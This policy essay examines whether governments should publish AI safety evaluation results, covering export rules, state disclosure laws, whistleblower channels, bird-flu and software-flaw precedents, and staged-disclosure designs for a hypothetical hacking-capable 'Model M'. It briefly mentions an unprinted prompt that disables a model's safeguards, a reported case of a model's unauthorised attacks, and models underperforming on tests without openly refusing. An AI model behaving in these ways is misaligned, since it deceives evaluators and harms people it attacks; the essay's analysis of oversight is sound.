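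Merve Hickok, in an article that Hendrix cites, warned that even developers might never learn how their own models had scored if they lacked security clearances. They would then have to decide, without seeing the government's evidence, whether a model was safe to release.

Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as exporting it, so a company might have to keep the details of a test from some of its staff. Ordinary commercial export rules generally don't cover unclassified information that anyone can freely read, so a company might be able to publish a score even when it couldn't privately send a technical explanation of the score to an engineer in London. The rules for military technology are tighter and can require approval before publication.

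### What the states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish the general methods they use to manage such risks. Under the law, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

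Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't use the state's records law to obtain those reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 could require the developer to disclose something about Model M that the federal agency had withheld. The developer's own result, 33 successes in 50 attempts, would probably form part of its risk assessment, so the company might have to summarise it, though it wouldn't have to publish the number. The company could also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It would have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted version for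 five years.

Federal secrecy overrides California's law in two ways. A company can redact classified information, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the company's contract with a federal body. If a CAISI agreement barred the company from mentioning a test, the company could argue that it no longer had to disclose that test. Outsiders couldn't assess that argument without reading the agreement.

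New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. No state can order a federal agency to release a classified result, so these laws can only require developers to disclose what they know and may lawfully share.

Congress could weaken state oversight. The September Senate proposal would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues.

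### What outsiders can measure again

Once the public can use Model M, an independent laboratory can test it without asking any government. The GAO's experiment shows what such tests can find. But the public version differs from the one the government tested, and a developer can suspend a tester's account.

| Government's finding on Model M | Can outsiders measure it after release? | Main difficulty |
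|---|---|---|
| 31 successful attacks in 50 attempts, without safeguards | Roughly | The public version may refuse to try |
| A prompt that disables the safeguards | Yes, if they can find it or one like it | The developer may have fixed the flaw |
| Its score on the NSA's classified benchmark | No | They don't have the test |
| How an earlier version behaved before release | No | The developer may never release that version |

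If outsiders build their own simulated hospital and the public Model M succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts, they can't tell whether the model is worse at hacking than the government found or refused more often. They could count the refusals separately, but a model may perform below its ability without openly refusing. The most reliable solution is for the developer to give them a version without safeguards. But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access or stop using those evaluators.

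Chance also makes small tests hard to compare. If a model succeeds with frequency *p* in *n* attempts, a rough 95% range for its true success rate is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A result of 31 successes in 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 49% to 75%. A laboratory that measured 29 in 50 would therefore have found no real disagreement with the government. Anthropic objected that the GAO had run too few trials to compare one chatbot with another, and the GAO accepted the objection.

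Open-weight models are much easier to check. Anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, remove its safeguards and repeat the public parts of CAISI's tests. The results outsiders can check most easily are therefore the ones the American government is already most willing to release.

### Protected channels for staff

A government employee may know that officials have suppressed a warning. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If the warning is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release, a CAISI evaluator could give it to a journalist without losing that protection.

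An agency's ban on publication wouldn't remove whistleblower protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some flights to save money. His agency fired him for breaking its secrecy regulations. The Supreme Court ruled for him because only a statute, not a regulation, could make the disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". An evaluator would still run a risk, since a statute protecting companies' trade secrets might cover parts of the report.

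A classified warning has to go through official channels. The evaluator could take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal employees. Neither would publish the warning, but either could make the evaluator's agency investigate.

NSA employees have a separate procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence delayed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

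Company employees have narrower protection. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes straight to the press. Federal law also lets employees give trade secrets to the government in confidence when they suspect a crime, but it doesn't let an uncleared official receive classified information.

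Some employees speak publicly without using any of these channels. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was describing his colleagues' fears rather than a government test. If he had worked on a classified evaluation, he could have voiced the same fear in general terms, but he would have had to leave out the result that caused it.

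## Do the reasons for secrecy justify it?

Governments have good reasons to hide how an AI test works and any dangerous details it uncovers. Those reasons are much weaker for hiding a score or a warning, and they rarely justify hiding the fact that officials tested a model already on sale. Most of these reasons also expire as rivals catch up and companies repair flaws.

The American government has said little about its reasons for secrecy. When officials told AI companies in August 2026 that they wouldn't publish the review framework, the White House didn't respond to a question about why, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The officials also said they were planning a public event to promote the framework. Much of the case for secrecy therefore has to come from commentators, official practice, and older disputes about dangerous information.

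### Would publication help attackers?

Criminals and hostile states may not know what a new model can do for them. They would learn this from a published result, so the government should withhold it. The White House has made a similar argument about parts of the evaluation process.

That reasoning works for the prompt that disables Model M's safeguards, because anyone could use it. It works less well for the score of 31 break-ins in 50 attempts. A criminal could learn from the score that Model M is worth trying, but most criminals would probably try a new frontier model anyway.

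A dispute about bird flu shows how hard it can be to publish a finding while hiding the method. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, to review both papers before publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over the journals.

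That December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the recommendation on as non-binding advice, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

The compromise lasted about three months. Health officials tracking bird flu needed the missing details, and the government couldn't find a secure way to send them. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Export rules were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

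In March 2012 the board considered revised papers. One of the scientists had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when it spread through the air. The board now voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's with some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers wouldn't enable misuse soon and might help officials recognise dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its benefits were distant.

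An AI agency could learn from this case that redaction works only if the agency can get the hidden part to the people who need it. But the two situations differ in two ways. A recipe for a virus can stay dangerous for decades, while a model's score soon becomes outdated. Also, the board had to persuade scientists who wanted to publish not to, whereas an agency that tests Model M can hide the result by doing nothing.

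NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later proposed four signs that research might need restricting:

- it could cause substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
- defences are missing or inadequate
- someone could misuse it with little extra information and readily available skills or materials

The board didn't require all four, since one very serious danger might be enough. Model M's prompt would probably meet all four until the developer blocked it. The score would not meet the last, because a criminal who knew it would still need the model and a way past its safeguards.

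### Do published tests stop working?

A developer that sees the test questions can train a model to pass or fail them, so a government that wants an accurate measurement should keep them secret. CAISI and AISI evidently accept this reasoning, because some of the benchmarks they used on Kimi K3 were private.

The danger also exists outside AI. In 2015 regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

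But this argument supports hiding the questions, not the scores. AISI described its Zero Energy test and published the results without releasing the simulated network. A developer could still learn something from scores alone by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scored highest. If 20 versions each had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would score about 63% on a test of 50 attempts. The agency could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions. Hiding the scores from the public wouldn't help, because the agency would normally share them with the developer.

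Jake Taylor, who set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, thinks governments can publish more of the actual tests. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is limited because a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows how it works, since the key is still secret, whereas a test stops measuring ability once models have learned the answers. Taylor's proposal avoids most of this problem because he would keep the classified tests and add public ones.

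Critics most naturally compare AI evaluations to car crash tests. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Carmakers know how the test works, and a car designed to do well in it will usually protect its passengers better. But an AI developer that knows the test questions can raise a model's score without improving the model. Another difference is that a bad crash result gives criminals nothing useful. Crash tests are therefore a good precedent for publishing an AI model's score, but not for publishing the questions.

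### Would companies stop cooperating?

Companies that share models voluntarily might stop if a damaging result became public, and the government would then know less about dangerous models. On this view, confidentiality protects the public even though it keeps people uninformed. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 seem to rest on similar reasoning.

Some of the best evidence for secrecy comes from GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which relies on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official saying that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". That is a good reason to protect what companies report, but it has little bearing on scores the government measures itself.

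Companies don't seem to need complete secrecy. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times. But CAISI's own reports were about Chinese models, so OpenAI's support doesn't show how it would react to a damaging report about an OpenAI model.

AISI's record is a better test. OpenAI can't have welcomed AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, but by December AISI had also published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the bad publicity evidently didn't end their cooperation. One company's behaviour is limited evidence, and a smaller developer might be less willing to risk bad publicity.

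Secrecy can also discourage cooperation. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the August briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. But a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Should a state keep its advantage?

One argument for secrecy is that a government that learns early how well a model hacks can use the knowledge for its own attacks and defences, but publishing the result would give other governments the same knowledge. A columnist at Semafor makes this case, arguing that the real purpose of the review framework is to give the American government a head start on what is coming.

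American agencies have faced a similar choice about software for years. When the NSA finds a flaw in a popular program, it can tell the maker, who can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials weigh these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

Keeping software flaws secret has sometimes caused harm. By 2017 the US government had lost control of some classified hacking tools, and attackers had used them around the world. One tool helped the WannaCry attack spread through British hospitals that May. In November, amid concern that the government was hoarding flaws, the White House first published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose, The Washington Times (2017) reports.

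According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. The number of flaws it kept is not public, and the intelligence agencies don't collect figures on how many of the disclosed flaws have been fixed. The figures therefore can't show whether officials strike the right balance, but they do show that officials sometimes change their minds.

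The comparison fits Model M's dangerous prompt better than its score, because a company can fix a flaw but can't easily remove a model's general hacking skill without making it worse at programming. The developer can also test the model, so the government isn't the only one with this knowledge. If anyone can download a comparable model six to eight months later, the head start is short. The argument therefore supports temporary secrecy, most plausibly for an intelligence agency's test of an unreleased model.

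| Reason for secrecy | Method | Score | Judgement | Existence of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn from it | Yes | Sometimes, before release | Rarely | Rarely |
| Published tests stop working | Yes | No | No | No |
| Companies would stop cooperating | Only the company's own secrets | Perhaps, before release | Perhaps, before release | Only for an unreleased model |
| The state would lose an advantage | Yes | For some months | For some months | For some intelligence tests |

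### What secrecy costs everyone else

People can protect themselves only from dangers they know about. If a government test is the only source of that knowledge, the government should share it. The review framework apparently does little to help, since it includes no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A public warning would reach criminals as well as hospitals, which is a reason to warn the hospitals first but doesn't justify warning no one. Private warnings also can't reach everyone who needs them, because the government doesn't know who is about to buy Model M.

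Critics also argue that officials make mistakes that outsiders can't correct without seeing the work. AISI disclosed the router mistake in its Zero Energy test, so readers could take it into account. But the companies that discussed the American framework are essentially relying on memory to know what it contains, according to Axios. If two developers remember the definition of a covered model differently, they can't check which of them is right.

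Publication isn't the only way to catch errors. In the bird-flu case, the board corrected its view of the danger in a closed meeting, after hearing from the scientists and from security officials. But somebody who knows the subject and has a reason to disagree must be able to see the evidence.

Officials who decide in secret which organisations get a powerful model early can also favour their friends without anyone being able to prove it. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal software company, said in a declaration for Protect Democracy's lawsuit that about 100 organisations reportedly had early access, and that he didn't know whether his competitors were among them or how to apply. Tom Chavez, an investor, said that secret rules favour established companies because start-ups have no government-relations departments.

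Protect Democracy chose these witnesses because they supported its case, and no evidence has emerged that officials favoured anyone. A government could also reasonably worry that a public list of organisations with an advanced hacking model would show thieves where to steal it. The government could still publish the criteria for joining the list, which would answer Rothrock's second complaint without naming anyone.

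Finally, citizens and their representatives can't judge the rules without reading them. California was considering its own AI standards in August 2026, and State Senator Josh Becker complained in another declaration that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, objected to a rulebook that only technology companies could read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears that the rules will be too burdensome, also criticised the secrecy.

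This is the strongest argument for publishing the framework, but it doesn't require publishing every result. Voters don't need to know how Model M performed to judge a rule such as "officials will test each model's hacking ability for up to 30 days."

Semafor's columnist agrees that the secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and notes that governments don't approve drugs by secret methods or test car safety in secret. But he thinks critics are wrong to suspect a cover-up, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades to become safe, and says private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does.

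Governments can measure particular dangers, as AISI's December results and CAISI's July scores show, though he is probably right that no government can certify a frontier model as safe. If the framework contains little worth hiding, officials could publish it with little risk.

### How often officials keep too much secret

Officials can apply a good argument for secrecy to the wrong document. In 2006 government auditors examined a sample of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives on national security grounds. They found 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). The Federation's *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* reports that the government's oversight office later reviewed more than 1,000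 classified documents and questioned over a quarter of the classifications.

These figures don't give an error rate for secrecy decisions about AI. The first sample consisted of historical records, and the second review raised doubts without proving that each decision was wrong. Both covered only what officials had tried to keep secret, so neither measured how often officials released something dangerous.

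Intelligence leaders have said that too much secrecy harms security. In a letter to two senators, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote that problems with the classification system "undermine our national security" because they delay sharing information with allies, overseers and the public (ODNI, 2022). An AI agency that classified its warning about Model M could create the same problem if hospital security staff lacked the clearance to read it.

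### Between full publication and silence

An agency can share part of a result, share it later, or share it with a few people first. Suppose it finishes testing Model M on 1 March. In 20 of the 31 successful break-ins, the model used a previously unknown flaw in a program that lets doctors log in from home. About 400 real hospitals use that program. The developer releases Model M on 1 April, and the program's maker has a fix ready on 15 April.

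| Design | Who learns something | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of tests | Everyone | The agency tested Model M's hacking ability | 1 April |
| Summary without methods | Everyone | The score of 31 in 50 and the warning that hospitals are at risk | 1 April |
| Delayed release | Everyone | The full report, except the prompt that disables the safeguards | 10 June |
| Private warning first | The program's maker and the 400 hospitals | The flaw, and how to limit the damage until the fix arrives | 2 March |
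| Independent cleared panel | The panel, then everyone | The panel sees everything, and the public learns whether it thinks the secrecy is justified | 15 March, then 1 April |

A public list of tests reveals the least. If the agency lists a test only after the model's release, it avoids revealing an unreleased product. Once the test is listed, the agency can no longer give an NCND reply about it, and a requester can ask for that particular report. An intelligence agency that couldn't accept this could publish yearly totals instead, as the government does for software flaws.

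The summary would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy Model M, and AISI already publishes results in roughly this form. The agency would have to word the summary carefully, because even mentioning remote logins on 1 April, two weeks before the fix, would show attackers where to look. Taylor's public tests would go further by showing people what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. He would start with subjects such as biodefence and child safety.

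How long to delay the full report depends on how quickly hospitals install the fix. Suppose half of the remaining hospitals install it every two weeks. After *t* weeks, the number still exposed is

400 × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

That leaves 100 hospitals after four weeks, 25 after eight and about 6 after twelve. Waiting from the fourth week to the eighth protects 75 more hospitals, but waiting another four weeks protects only about 19. The agency might therefore publish after eight weeks, on 10 June, and contact the last 25 hospitals directly. Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, so these numbers overstate how much secrecy protects hospitals after the fix comes out.

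A private warning helps the hospitals soonest, but only if the agency knows which ones to warn. Officials must also decide whom to tell first, which brings back the worry about favouritism. The agency should check that the hospitals install the fix, since the government's experience with software flaws shows that it can disclose a problem without learning whether anyone solved it.

An independent panel would check whether the agency's reasons for secrecy were good, though it wouldn't warn anyone by itself. The NSABB did a similar check on bird flu research after a classified briefing. It published its reasons and the minority's objections, so the public learned more than just its decision. But its advice was not binding. An AI panel would need at least the right to publish its disagreement, or the agency could ignore it without the public knowing.

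*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The government would license private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. As described there, these independent checks would apply to the companies, not to the government's decisions about what to keep secret.

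The agency could combine these designs by warning the hospitals on 2 March, publishing the list entry and summary on 1 April, and releasing the rest on 10 June, with the panel checking each decision. That schedule depends on having a flaw to fix. If the danger came from Model M's general skill at hacking, no repair would make the full report safe to publish, and the agency would have to choose another date, perhaps when anyone could download a comparable model.
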